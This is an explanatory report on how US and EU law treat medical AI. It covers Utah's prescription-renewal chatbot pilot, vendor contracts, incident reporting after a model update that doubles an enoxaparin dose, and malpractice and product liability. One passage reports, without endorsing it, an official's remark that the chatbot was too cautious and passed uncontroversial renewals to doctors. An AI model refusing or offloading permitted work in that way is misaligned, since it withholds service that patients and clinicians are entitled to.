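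Utah is testing an exception. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can relax rules for a particular AI product for a limited, supervised period. The agency that regulates the field must also join the agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Earlier agreements covered a mental-health app for teenagers and a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions, as JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* reports. In January 2026 the state announced a bolder agreement with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions. Deseret News (2026) reported that the programme had gone live the month before.

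A patient confirms their identity on a website and answers questions about their medicines and medical history. The chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, then either renews it or passes the patient to one of the company's doctors (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Associated Press). In July the list of eligible medicines had 190 entries.

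The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of doctor review for prescriptions renewed by AI. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each one soon afterwards. In the third, doctors check only a random sample. The AI may renew prescriptions for certain chronic conditions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It must ask about side effects, allergies, interactions and whether the drug still works, and must hand complex or contradictory cases to a doctor. Doctronic said at the launch that it had malpractice insurance covering the AI system itself.

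Early results are limited. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Where the AI and the supervising doctors disagreed, the company assessed the risk as no higher than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers found weaknesses that users could deliberately exploit, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

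A record without serious incidents is weak evidence of safety at this stage. Even if 1,000 renewals had gone through without one, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 330, at the 95% confidence level. The record also reflects the work of doctors, who approved every renewal. Disagreements between the doctors and the AI are better evidence about the AI alone, and the state has offered to share figures on them with its medical board.

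In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The state refused the next day, replying that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor still checked every renewal. That is a sound defence of the first phase, but it doesn't cover the third. If doctors sampled 5% of renewals, for example, about 95 of every 100 unsafe ones would reach patients unchecked.

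Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the board, told Perrone that the list included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Smith often finds after six months that a patient's condition has changed. The chatbot's questions should catch some of these changes, but only those the patient knows about. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, said Doctronic had so far been too cautious, passing uncontroversial cases to doctors. The state has removed several medicines from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

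Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, doesn't oppose AI prescribing but thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. The only paper on the technology at that point was by Doctronic's own scientists, who found that its diagnoses matched those of human doctors in 80% of 500 telehealth consultations. Diagnosis is a different skill from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug.

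Utah can waive its own rules but not federal device law. Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The company's position looks legally weak, because the federal exclusion for decision support covers only software that helps a professional decide. The maker of UpDoc, an insulin app, obtained FDA clearance even though a clinician sets the app's limits in advance.

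Utah's trial has grown. In October, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Nolla Health may use AI to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. This goes beyond Doctronic's agreement, because a first prescription requires a diagnosis. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the trial, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Each waiver covers a specific product, so a Utah hospital could not rely on Doctronic's agreement to let its own model renew prescriptions.

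Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. The Cicero Institute, a think tank that supplied the template for many of these bills, attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' economic fears. Doctors do have an economic interest, but Bressman's request for evidence is reasonable regardless.

### Voluntary standards

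The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. Under the guidance, hospitals should set up AI governance, protect patients' privacy, tell patients about the use of AI, secure the data, monitor each tool's quality, report safety events confidentially, assess risk and bias, and train staff.

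A hospital does not lose its accreditation for ignoring this guidance, but a patient's lawyer could cite it in court as evidence of what a careful hospital does. The coalition also publishes its own model card template, which a hospital could ask vendors to complete if ONC abolishes the federal one. Because technology companies belong to the coalition, a hospital should treat the completed card as a starting point for its own tests.

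### A checklist for the hospital that uses a general model for diagnosis

If doctors at a Colorado hospital enter symptoms and test results into a general chatbot under an institutional licence, no frontier law adds to the hospital's duties. A few of the documents that frontier developers publish could help the hospital meet the duties it already has.

| Check | What the hospital should do | Help from frontier-law documents |
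|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Confirm that the developer's terms allow clinical use | Yes, the transparency report states intended uses and restrictions |
| Section 1557 | List the chatbot as a decision tool, test it for bias and record any fixes | Little, since developers need not publish results by patient group |
| Health-records rule | Ask for a model card if the tool comes with the records software, and for equivalent information if it does not | Some general facts about the model |
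| HIPAA | Sign a business associate agreement and block personal accounts | None |
| Colorado notice | Mention advanced technologies in the notice of patients' rights by 1 January 2027 | None |
| Hiring and financial assistance | Keep the chatbot out of these decisions or make the required disclosures | None |
| Psychotherapy | Require professional review, and consent for recording | None |
| Licensing | Have a clinician make each diagnosis, with enough time to disagree | None |
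| Voluntary guidance | Name a responsible committee, monitor errors and train staff | Little, because the states' incident summaries will be anonymous |

Instead of the Colorado items, a hospital in Texas would require each doctor to review the AI-assisted record and tell the patient about the AI. A hospital group that works in both states could adopt the Texas practice everywhere, since a doctor who tells every patient about the AI will rarely break another state's disclosure rule.

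## Contracts, model updates and incident reports

Frontier AI laws affect hospitals and device makers mainly through public disclosures and contract terms. A developer must publish certain facts about its model. It also sets conditions of use for companies that build on the model, and those companies put similar conditions in their contracts with hospitals. When an update goes wrong, these contracts often determine how soon a hospital finds out, because the reporting laws mostly require reports to governments.

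### What a buyer can learn from the published documents

The transparency report is the most useful of these documents for a buyer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires it to list the model's intended uses, restrictions, release date and supported languages. The release date lets a hospital check whether the vendor tested this version or an older one. A hospital with many Polish-speaking patients can see whether the model supports Polish, but not how accurately the model interprets a description of chest pain in Polish.

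Illinois requires large developers to publish their summaries of catastrophic-risk tests in a machine-readable format, so a big buyer could track changes to them automatically. A drug company might learn from the summaries why a model refuses questions about toxins.

In its safety framework, the developer explains how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. This matters to every device maker because the developer sets that threshold itself, and a change that shifts drug doses may fall below it. Even for a substantial change, the developer can wait until the day of release to publish the report, which gives a device maker no time to test.

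From 2028, the Illinois audit summary will show whether a developer follows its own procedures. If an auditor found that a company had skipped its pre-release review, a hospital would have good reason to ask how the company tests routine updates.

None of these documents has to include diagnostic accuracy or results by patient group, so a hospital has to get those figures from the vendor's tests of the finished product or produce them itself. Akerman sums up the Illinois approach as transparency followed by "buyer beware".

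### Whether the laws create new exposure for buyers

In Law360's *State AI Safety Laws Raise New Liabilities For Healthcare Cos*, attorneys at McDermott warn that healthcare and life science companies using third-party AI tools face new compliance obligations and potential consumer-protection liabilities.

If the warning refers to the three frontier laws, its claim about compliance obligations is hard to support, because those laws put their duties on developers. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois’s New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that the Illinois law is not aimed at the tools most businesses build or customise in-house. Only companies that fine-tune frontier models have reason to question whether they count as developers. The warning is sounder if it covers state AI laws in general. McDermott's Lisa Mazur discusses state action on chatbots, insurers' approval of treatment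 and algorithmic bias in Healthcare Innovation's *States Putting More Scrutiny on Patient-Facing AI Use Cases*, and some of those laws bind hospitals.

Consumer-protection liability is more plausible, because a company's own advertising can create it. Suppose a vendor advertises that its treatment planner runs on "independently audited, safe AI". The Illinois audit does not test medical safety, so the slogan could mislead buyers. A state attorney general could sue the vendor under an ordinary consumer-protection law. A hospital that repeated the slogan to patients would run a similar risk.

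A patient could also use published restrictions as evidence in an ordinary negligence case against a hospital. The hospital will struggle to argue that it didn't know the developer discouraged clinical use if the developer posted that restriction on its website, as the law requires.

The frontier laws therefore add some risk for buyers, most of it avoidable. A hospital should read the transparency report before it signs, record how it dealt with each restriction, and keep the audit out of its marketing.

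### Permitted uses, fixed versions and notice of changes

*The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reported that the American Medical Association wants accountability to rest with the party best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. That is also a sensible way to divide duties in a contract.

The contract should first establish that the developer permits the medical use. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review health advice before it reached a consumer. Google's 2025 terms for its Gemini API barred use in clinical practice and any use that needed clearance from a medical device regulator. Developers revise these terms, and large customers can negotiate exceptions, so a vendor needs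 the current terms and written confirmation that they permit its product.

The vendor is the right party to ask, because it knows the product's purpose, but only the developer can give permission. Without that permission, the developer could suspend the vendor's account, and every hospital using the product would lose access at once. A breach of the terms could also weaken the vendor's position in court after an injury.

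The vendor has to select a fixed version of the model instead of a name that always points to the newest one, and only the developer can keep that version running. Without a fixed version, the product can change even if the vendor does nothing. The contract should also cover the parts around the model, such as safety filters. If the developer tightened a filter without changing the model's weights, a pain-management tool might then refuse to discuss opioid doses.

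A fixed model version keeps its old faults, and the developer has to reserve computing capacity for a model that most customers no longer use. Vendors should therefore expect to pay for long support and to accept urgent security fixes, provided the developer announces them.

Notice of a model's retirement gives a device maker time to test a replacement. In 2025 Anthropic's public policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model. That is reasonable for most software but short for a medical device. If a device maker needed 30 days to test the new model and the FDA then took its target of 90 days to review a new application, the product would have no cleared version for two months after the old model was retired. The gap could be longer because the FDA's 90-day count stops while the company answers questions. A device maker should ask for at least six months'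 notice, with both the old and new models available throughout.

The vendor must in turn notify the hospital, which needs to know when to watch outputs more closely. A hospital that uses a general chatbot without a vendor should ask the developer for the same notice.

### Logs, monitoring and the cost of an injury

The vendor is best placed to keep the main log, because its software assembles each request and receives each answer. The log should record the time, the exact model version, the patient data sent and the answer. The hospital has the rest of the evidence, including what the clinician changed and what the patient received. Developers often agree to delete medical prompts and answers quickly to protect privacy, so a vendor that relies on the developer's copy may find that it has been deleted.

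Without logs, nobody can identify the patients who received a faulty recommendation. The frontier laws don't require such logs. They require developers to keep the unredacted parts of their published documents for five years, but those documents don't contain outputs for individual patients.

Monitoring needs both the hospital and the vendor. The hospital sees which patients get worse, and the vendor can compare results from all its customers. Suppose an update makes 1% of dose recommendations wrong. A hospital that receives 20 recommendations a day has an 18% chance of getting at least one wrong recommendation on the first day. A vendor that serves 30 such hospitals handles 600 recommendations and is almost certain to have several errors in its data that day. The contract should require hospitals to send corrections to the vendor and the vendor to analyse them promptly, since otherwise each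 hospital may dismiss its case as a one-off.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. The standard commercial terms that OpenAI and Anthropic offered in 2025 indemnified customers against certain intellectual-property claims, but not patient injuries, and capped most liability at the previous twelve months' fees. If a vendor paid $300,000 a year for a model and faced $6 million in injury claims, such a cap would let it recover at most $300,000 from the model's developer, or 5% of the claims.

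A fairer split would make each party responsible for what it controls. The developer would cover losses from changes it made without the agreed notice, the vendor would cover losses from faults in its product, and the hospital would cover losses from use against the instructions. Developers have little reason to offer these terms to small customers. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told a conference that health systems and frontier developers were in a "standoff" over who would control AI agents and take responsibility for them, Tanner reported. Hospitals are particularly worried that agents could leave protected systems and expose patients' records.

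A start-up may be unable to pay what it owes under an indemnity, so the vendor should carry insurance that expressly covers injuries caused by AI outputs. The hospital must also check its own policies, because since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. Anderson thinks Doctronic's malpractice insurance for its prescription chatbot may be a sign that more technology companies will accept shared liability.

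### An update that doubles a dose

Suppose that 30 hospitals in California, New York and Illinois use an FDA-cleared treatment-planning product. The vendor's fine-tuned model proposes the plan, and another company's frontier model extracts laboratory results from the patient's record. The vendor has not pinned the product to one version of the frontier model. On Monday 1 March 2027, when all three state laws are in force, the frontier model's developer updates it.

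The drug is enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner that the kidneys remove. At treatment doses, patients usually get 1 mg per kilogram twice a day, but only once a day if their creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 millilitres a minute. A common formula estimates the clearance from a blood test for creatinine:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg × 0.85 for women ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

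An 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg has a current creatinine of 1.8, so her clearance is about 24 and she should get 60 mg once a day. After the update, the model picks the oldest result in her record, 0.9. The formula now gives a clearance of 47, so the product proposes 60 mg twice a day. Many patients get that dose, so it does not look wrong to a busy doctor.

| Hour | Time | Event | Legal effect |
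|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday 09:00 | The developer replaces the model under the same name | It must publish a new transparency report only if the change is substantial |
| 2 | Monday 11:00 | A Chicago doctor approves the doubled daily dose | None |
| 49 | Wednesday 10:00 | The patient has a stomach bleed and needs a transfusion; staff assume it is a known side effect | The hospital's reporting period has probably not started |
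| 55 | Wednesday 16:00 | A hospital pharmacist notices the old test result | The hospital has until 17 March to report the injury to the vendor |
| 56 | Wednesday 17:00 | The pharmacist phones the vendor | The vendor has until 2 April to report to the FDA |
| 60 | Wednesday 21:00 | A patient in New York dies of a brain haemorrhage after the same error | That hospital's period starts when its medical staff have reason to suspect the product |
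| 72 | Thursday 09:00 | The vendor traces the fault to the update and switches off dosing | If urgent action is needed to protect public health, the FDA deadline becomes 11 March |
| 73 | Thursday 10:00 | The vendor tells the developer | The developer owes no report under the state frontier laws |
| 75 | Thursday 12:00 | The developer restores the old version | It has no duty under those laws to tell other customers why |

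The hospital's reporting period starts late because of how device law defines awareness. Under *21 CFR Part 803* (2024), a hospital becomes aware when its medical personnel obtain information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. A bleed in a patient on a blood thinner doesn't by itself suggest that software contributed. A vendor normally becomes aware when any of its employees does, so a call to the support desk counts.

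Keeping the model version fixed would have prevented the incident. A nightly run of standard cases could have caught the error on Monday night, after one or two extra injections instead of two days of them. The vendor also spent 16 hours looking for the cause before it switched off dosing. A contract could require the vendor to suspend a function as soon as a hospital reports a credible dosing error.

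American device reporting rules do not require the vendor to warn the other hospitals on Wednesday evening. If the vendor corrects the product to reduce a health risk, it normally has ten working days to report the correction to the FDA, which can also order it to notify users. A careful vendor would call every customer immediately, but the contract should require this and set a deadline in hours.

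### Who must report what

The American device deadlines below come from FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. The New York deadlines come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422*, under which the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline | Triggered by the dosing error? |
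|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital | Death linked to a device | FDA and device maker | 10 work days | Yes |
| US hospital | Serious injury linked to a device | Device maker, or the FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 work days | Yes |
| US device maker | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | FDA | 30 calendar days | Yes |
| US device maker | Event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm | FDA | 5 work days | Probably |
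| Frontier developer, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No |
| Frontier developer, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No |
| Frontier developer, SB 315 | Critical safety incident | Illinois emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | No |
| Frontier developer, all three states | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours | No |
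| EU device maker, device regulation | Serious incident | National authority | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat | Yes |
| EU device maker, AI Act | Breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | National authority | 15 days | Not by the error alone |
| EU provider of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Probably |
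| EU hospital, from August 2028 | Serious incident | Device maker, then importer or distributor and authorities | Immediately | Yes |

American hospitals must also send the FDA a yearly summary of their death and serious injury reports by 1 January.

The 24-hour rule in the state laws does not cover the dosing error, even though patients remain in danger until the vendor acts. The rule applies only to a critical safety incident, and an ordinary mistake after an authorised update is not one. If an intruder had altered the model's weights instead, a developer that learned of it at 10:00 on Thursday would have until 10:00 on Friday to alert an authority, until Sunday morning to report to New York and Illinois, and until 19 March to report to California. None of the three laws would require the developer to tell a hospital.

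The model developer has no duty under FDA device reporting either. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* covers a device "that you market", and this developer markets a general model. The vendor must report information from any source, including a warning from the developer, but the rule doesn't require the developer to warn the vendor.

### How the EU rules differ

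The AI Act largely exempts medical devices from its general rule on reporting serious incidents, which would otherwise cover a patient's death. Under *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the maker of an AI medical device has to report only breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries. If a triage tool systematically gave disabled patients a lower priority, its maker might have to report this under the AI Act even if nobody had yet been physically harmed.

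It is unclear whether Article 73 already applies, but device makers probably have nothing to report under it before August 2028. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a device as high-risk are delayed until then. Article 73 itself appears to have taken effect on 2 August 2026, because the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* delays three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay does not extend to duties outside Chapter III.

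The hospital's own duty under the AI Act also starts in August 2028. Until then, national law largely determines whether a European hospital must report a device incident. The Act will require the hospital to inform the device maker "immediately", which draft Commission guidance interprets as within 24 hours (Taylor Wessing, 2025). An American hospital has ten work days to send the same report. The Commission released its draft with a reporting template (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*).

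A voluntary EU code gives providers of models with systemic risk 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health. These reports may help the AI Office notice when one model has caused injuries through several unrelated products, but no American agency is guaranteed to receive such reports.

To protect evidence, EU device law also requires a maker to tell the authorities before it investigates an incident in a way that alters the device and could affect later findings about the cause. The AI Act has a similar rule for incidents reported under Article 73. A vendor can switch off the dosing function itself, but it needs the developer to preserve the faulty version, and probably only a contract can guarantee that.

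### When nobody has to tell the hospital

The most serious gap in the American rules is that neither device reporting rules nor the frontier laws require a developer that learns of a fault in its model to warn other vendors that use the model, or their hospitals. Another vendor's discharge planner might read kidney results with the same model and make the same mistake, even though the developer knows about the fault by Thursday morning. The FDA publishes device reports in a searchable database, but a report about one company's planner may not help a hospital that uses another company's product, particularly if the report doesn't name the underlying model.

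Near misses can also go unreported. If the Chicago pharmacist had caught the wrong dose before the first injection, the hospital could have reported the malfunction voluntarily but would have had no duty to. The vendor must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, but only after learning of it. Some device makers may also send malfunction reports to the FDA in quarterly summaries, so a pattern across hospitals could take months to appear.

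Even fewer duties apply if a doctor gets the wrong dose from a general chatbot that is not a medical device. There is no device maker to report to, and the chatbot's developer has no critical safety incident to report. Other laws may still require the hospital to act. California, for example, gives hospitals five days to tell the state health department about a death or serious disability associated with a medication error, or 24 hours if there is an ongoing urgent threat. That report concerns the hospital's error and need not reach the developer. The FDA's reporting rules for hospitals also don't cover a doctor's private office, even when it uses a cleared device.

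State agencies can share critical safety incident reports with other parts of government, so a health department might learn of an incident, but the three laws don't require them to. If a hospital reports an ordinary dosing error to one of these agencies, the agency has no duty to review the report.

A contract can close much of this gap if it requires the developer to warn its medical customers about any fault that could affect patient care. Developers serve thousands of companies and may not know which ones handle drug doses, so vendors could register their medical products with the developer and name a contact who answers at night. The developer could then call those contacts at 10:00 on Thursday, and the vendors could warn their hospitals before the next round of injections.

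## Who pays when a patient is harmed

In the United States, state injury law mostly determines who pays when an AI product contributes to a patient's injury, though judges have decided few cases about AI. A patient can sue the doctor, the hospital, the company that built the product and the company that trained the model inside it, but must prove different things against each.

Suppose a 61-year-old woman who used to smoke tells a hospital doctor about a six-week cough and unexplained weight loss. The doctor types this into a diagnostic assistant, which a software company built on another company's frontier model. The assistant ranks a lingering viral infection as the most likely cause and advises that the patient doesn't need a scan, so the doctor sends her home. Ten months later a scan finds lung cancer that has spread, and she dies the following year. Her family puts its losses at $2 million.

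| Defendant | What the family must prove | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Care below the professional standard caused the harm | A competent doctor could have made the same decision |
| Hospital | It answers for the doctor's mistake, or was itself careless with the tool | The doctor was an independent contractor, or the hospital had no reason to suspect a fault |
| Application developer | A defect in the product's design or warnings caused the harm | Software is not a product, or the company adequately warned the doctor |
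| Model developer | The model was defective, or its developer took a substantial part in building it into the product | The model is a general-purpose component and the fault lay in the product built on it |

### The claim against the doctor

A malpractice claim compares the doctor's decision with what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done. The patient's family normally needs a medical expert, who might testify that a former smoker with the patient's symptoms needs a chest scan. The AI assistant's advice is not a defence in itself, because the doctor makes the decision, but it can help show that the decision was reasonable, as a colleague's opinion might. It would help less if the software's log showed that the doctor spent only four seconds on the advice before accepting it.

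Doctors can also face claims for ignoring AI. In an issue brief on state policy, the American Medical Association asks what liability a doctor faces for "the use or non-use of AI tools". Once most clinics use a tool that reliably catches a disease, a patient's expert witness could argue that a competent doctor would have consulted it.

Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness. Suppose the patient had a 45% chance of surviving five years at her first visit and a 15% chance by the time of the scan. Under the traditional rule, which Texas follows, the family must show that prompt care would more likely than not have saved her. It probably wouldn't have, so the claim fails however careless the doctor was. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts instead treated the lost chance as the injury. Under that approach, our patient's chance fell by 30 percentage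 points, so her family could recover 30% of $2 million in damages, or $600,000. The court limited its decision to medical malpractice, so a software company could argue that it owes nothing on the same facts.

Some states also cap what doctors and hospitals pay. When a patient dies, California's 2026 limit on non-economic damages, such as those for grief, is $650,000 for the health professionals responsible and a separate $650,000 for hospitals. The caps don't apply to a company that only makes software, so a family has a financial reason to sue it too.

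### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Few real juries have considered AI advice, so researchers have tested how the public reacts to invented cases. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of treatment had harmed a patient. Each participant read one of four versions, in which the AI recommended either standard or non-standard care and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation.

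Participants judged a doctor more favourably for accepting AI advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. A doctor who rejected advice to give non-standard care, and gave standard care instead, got no similar benefit. Following AI advice therefore gives a doctor the least legal protection when the AI recommends something other doctors don't already do.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) assigned 1,334 adults to read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some participants learned that an AI system had also missed it, and others that the AI had flagged it. Some in each group also learned how often the system was wrong. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

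| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, with its error rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, with its false-alarm rate given | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Overruling a correct AI alert made the radiologist look worse, and agreeing with a mistaken AI gave no clear protection compared with using no AI. Information about error rates helped the radiologist considerably in the brain-bleed case, but in the lung-cancer case the effects were small enough to be due to chance. A hospital that knows its tool's error rates could therefore give its doctors useful evidence, though a judge would first have to admit it.

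In a follow-up by the same group, about three quarters of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result available. The share fell to just over half when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the result. But reading every scan twice takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons hospitals buy these tools.

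The percentages don't predict verdicts, because real jurors hear experts and lawyers, argue with each other and may have to divide blame among several defendants. The comparisons between groups are more informative, because random assignment means the groups differed mainly in what they read about the AI. The diagnostic assistant's case is closest to the version in which the AI also missed the abnormality, so the doctor should not expect the assistant's mistake to excuse the missed cancer.

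### The claim against the hospital

A hospital normally has to pay for an employed doctor's negligence, even if its managers did nothing wrong. If the doctor is an independent contractor, the family may still win against the hospital by showing that it presented the doctor to patients as its own. This is why Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI, asked who is responsible after an AI error, could answer "Right now it's the health system", as Tanner reported.

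The hospital can also be negligent in its own right. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court recognised duties to maintain safe and adequate equipment, choose competent doctors, oversee patient care, and adopt and enforce adequate policies. The family could apply these duties to an AI tool by showing, for example, that the hospital never tested the assistant on its own patients, gave doctors no training or ignored complaints about missed cancers. A target of eight patients an hour could also be evidence of negligence, because it leaves doctors little time to question the software.

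Under *Thompson*, a hospital is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, of the problem. A hospital that tested the assistant and found nothing unusual therefore has a good defence. That defence is weaker if the hospital avoided testing, because a court may hold it responsible for what a reasonable check would have revealed. State-run hospitals may also have partial immunity from lawsuits.

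### The claim against the application developer

In a product liability claim, the family would have to show that the assistant was defective, for example because its design was unsafe or because the company failed to warn about a known weakness. In some states, the family would not have to prove carelessness, although courts often weigh risks, benefits and costs in design claims much as they do in negligence cases.

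The company may reply that software is a service or information, not a product. American courts accepted this argument in many older cases, but they are becoming less willing to accept it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a chatbot proceed where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a claim that a hospital ordering system had contributed to a patient's brain injury by scheduling oxygen monitoring later than the surgeon intended. Neither court decided that the software was defective, and other courts need not follow either ruling.

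Many states require evidence of a reasonable alternative design to prove a design defect. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted in Medical Brief, says this can be hard with AI because patients may struggle to learn how a product works internally or to prove that it caused the outcome. He adds that the defendants may blame each other or may already have reallocated liability by contract.

A family might avoid part of this problem by criticising the software around the model. It could argue that the software should have included a fixed rule recommending a scan for any former smoker with a persistent cough and weight loss. A medical expert can defend that rule without explaining the model's billions of parameters. The family would still have to show that the doctor would have followed the recommendation.

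The company would probably answer a failure-to-warn claim with the learned intermediary doctrine, under which the maker of a prescription drug or device meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctor. The doctrine suits a tool sold only to doctors, though courts haven't settled whether it covers such software. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" may not be adequate if the company's own tests showed that the assistant often missed lung cancer in former smokers. The doctrine also fits poorly with an app that advises patients directly.

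Federal law blocks some state-law claims against device makers. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that makers of devices with premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, are protected from state-law claims that would impose requirements different from the federal ones. A patient can still sue if the maker broke a federal requirement and state law contains a parallel duty. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, and in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the Court declined to give the maker of a 510(k) device similar protection.

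An AI assistant that only gives doctors recommendations they can check may fall outside medical device law. Its maker then avoids FDA review but has no device approval that could block a lawsuit by the patient's family. To get that protection, a company has to go through the FDA's most expensive review process.

### The Alabama case on heart-screening software

A 2023 Alabama Supreme Court decision, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia), shows how a contract can affect the outcome, although reports sometimes describe the decision too broadly. Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited a clinic in Albertville in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it.

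The clinic licensed a screening programme of up to 31 tests from a company called HeartWise. Clinic staff ran the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas, where staff entered them into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report. Sampson's heart ultrasound came back normal, and his mother testified that a nurse practitioner in effect told him he was healthy. He died less than three weeks later of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle. One of the clinic's doctors said nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died, and he didn't believe the clinic had sent the images to HeartWise.

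HeartWise's licence made it responsible for processing reports "to aid physician in patient care", while the clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court relied partly on this division of work when it upheld judgment for HeartWise on negligence. The doctors were responsible for interpreting scans, diagnosing heart disease and referring patients to specialists.

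The family's complaint never alleged that HeartWise had entered data wrongly, used inaccurate criteria or designed the programme negligently, and the experts gave no evidence of these faults. The family's own cardiologist said the programme was built for people in their fifties and blamed the clinic for using it on a 29-year-old. The court added that the alleged mistakes concerned medical care, which a state malpractice act governs. Both sides agreed that this act did not cover HeartWise.

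The court revived a fraud claim against HeartWise over the company's website, because a jury could find that Sampson had relied on the site when he chose the clinic. It did not decide whether the advertising was false. One justice dissented on the fraud claim, noting that Sampson had written on a form that he heard about the clinic from his sister and had not ticked the box for the internet. The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors, but only because they had never asked the trial judge to dismiss those claims.

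Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, writes that the developer wasn't held liable because the licence left final decisions to doctors. This summary omits the family's lack of evidence and the revived fraud claim. The court accepted that an error in the report could foreseeably injure a patient, and it said HeartWise was responsible for entering data accurately and using accurate criteria. A family with proof that a diagnostic model was inaccurate could therefore distinguish its case from Sampson's. The decision binds only Alabama's courts and concerned software with fixed criteria, not a language model.

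A vendor's liability can depend on its marketing as much as on its licence terms. A contract that leaves every decision to the doctor may help the vendor against a negligence claim, but it does little if the vendor advertises that its product takes the guesswork out of diagnosis.

### The claim against the model developer

The model developer sold only a component of the assistant. Under a rule that many states follow, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and the defect caused the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component and the integration made the finished product defective.

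The family would struggle to prove that a general model is defective from one bad answer about a cough. The developer would argue that the model has thousands of uses, that the software company chose this one, and that only the software company could test the finished assistant. The developer would have a weaker defence if the model had a fault that would affect any use, such as mixing up the dates in a document, or if the developer had concealed a known problem.

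The family's better argument may be that the developer participated in the design. A developer does much more to shape the product if its engineers help fine-tune the model on medical cases, write its instructions and choose its tests than if it only sells access to the model. In *Garcia*, the judge let a claim proceed against Google as a component maker because the plaintiff alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the chatbot. The ruling came early in the case, and the judge did not decide whether the allegations were true or Google was at fault.

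Software developers lack the protection from patients' lawsuits that many suppliers of implant materials and parts have. That protection followed a dispute over Teflon, a general-purpose plastic that DuPont sold to a company that used it in jaw implants. When the implants failed, many patients sued DuPont because the implant maker had gone bankrupt. DuPont won its main appeal in 1996, but defending the cases was expensive, and some suppliers stopped selling materials for implants. Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects many of these suppliers from such claims.

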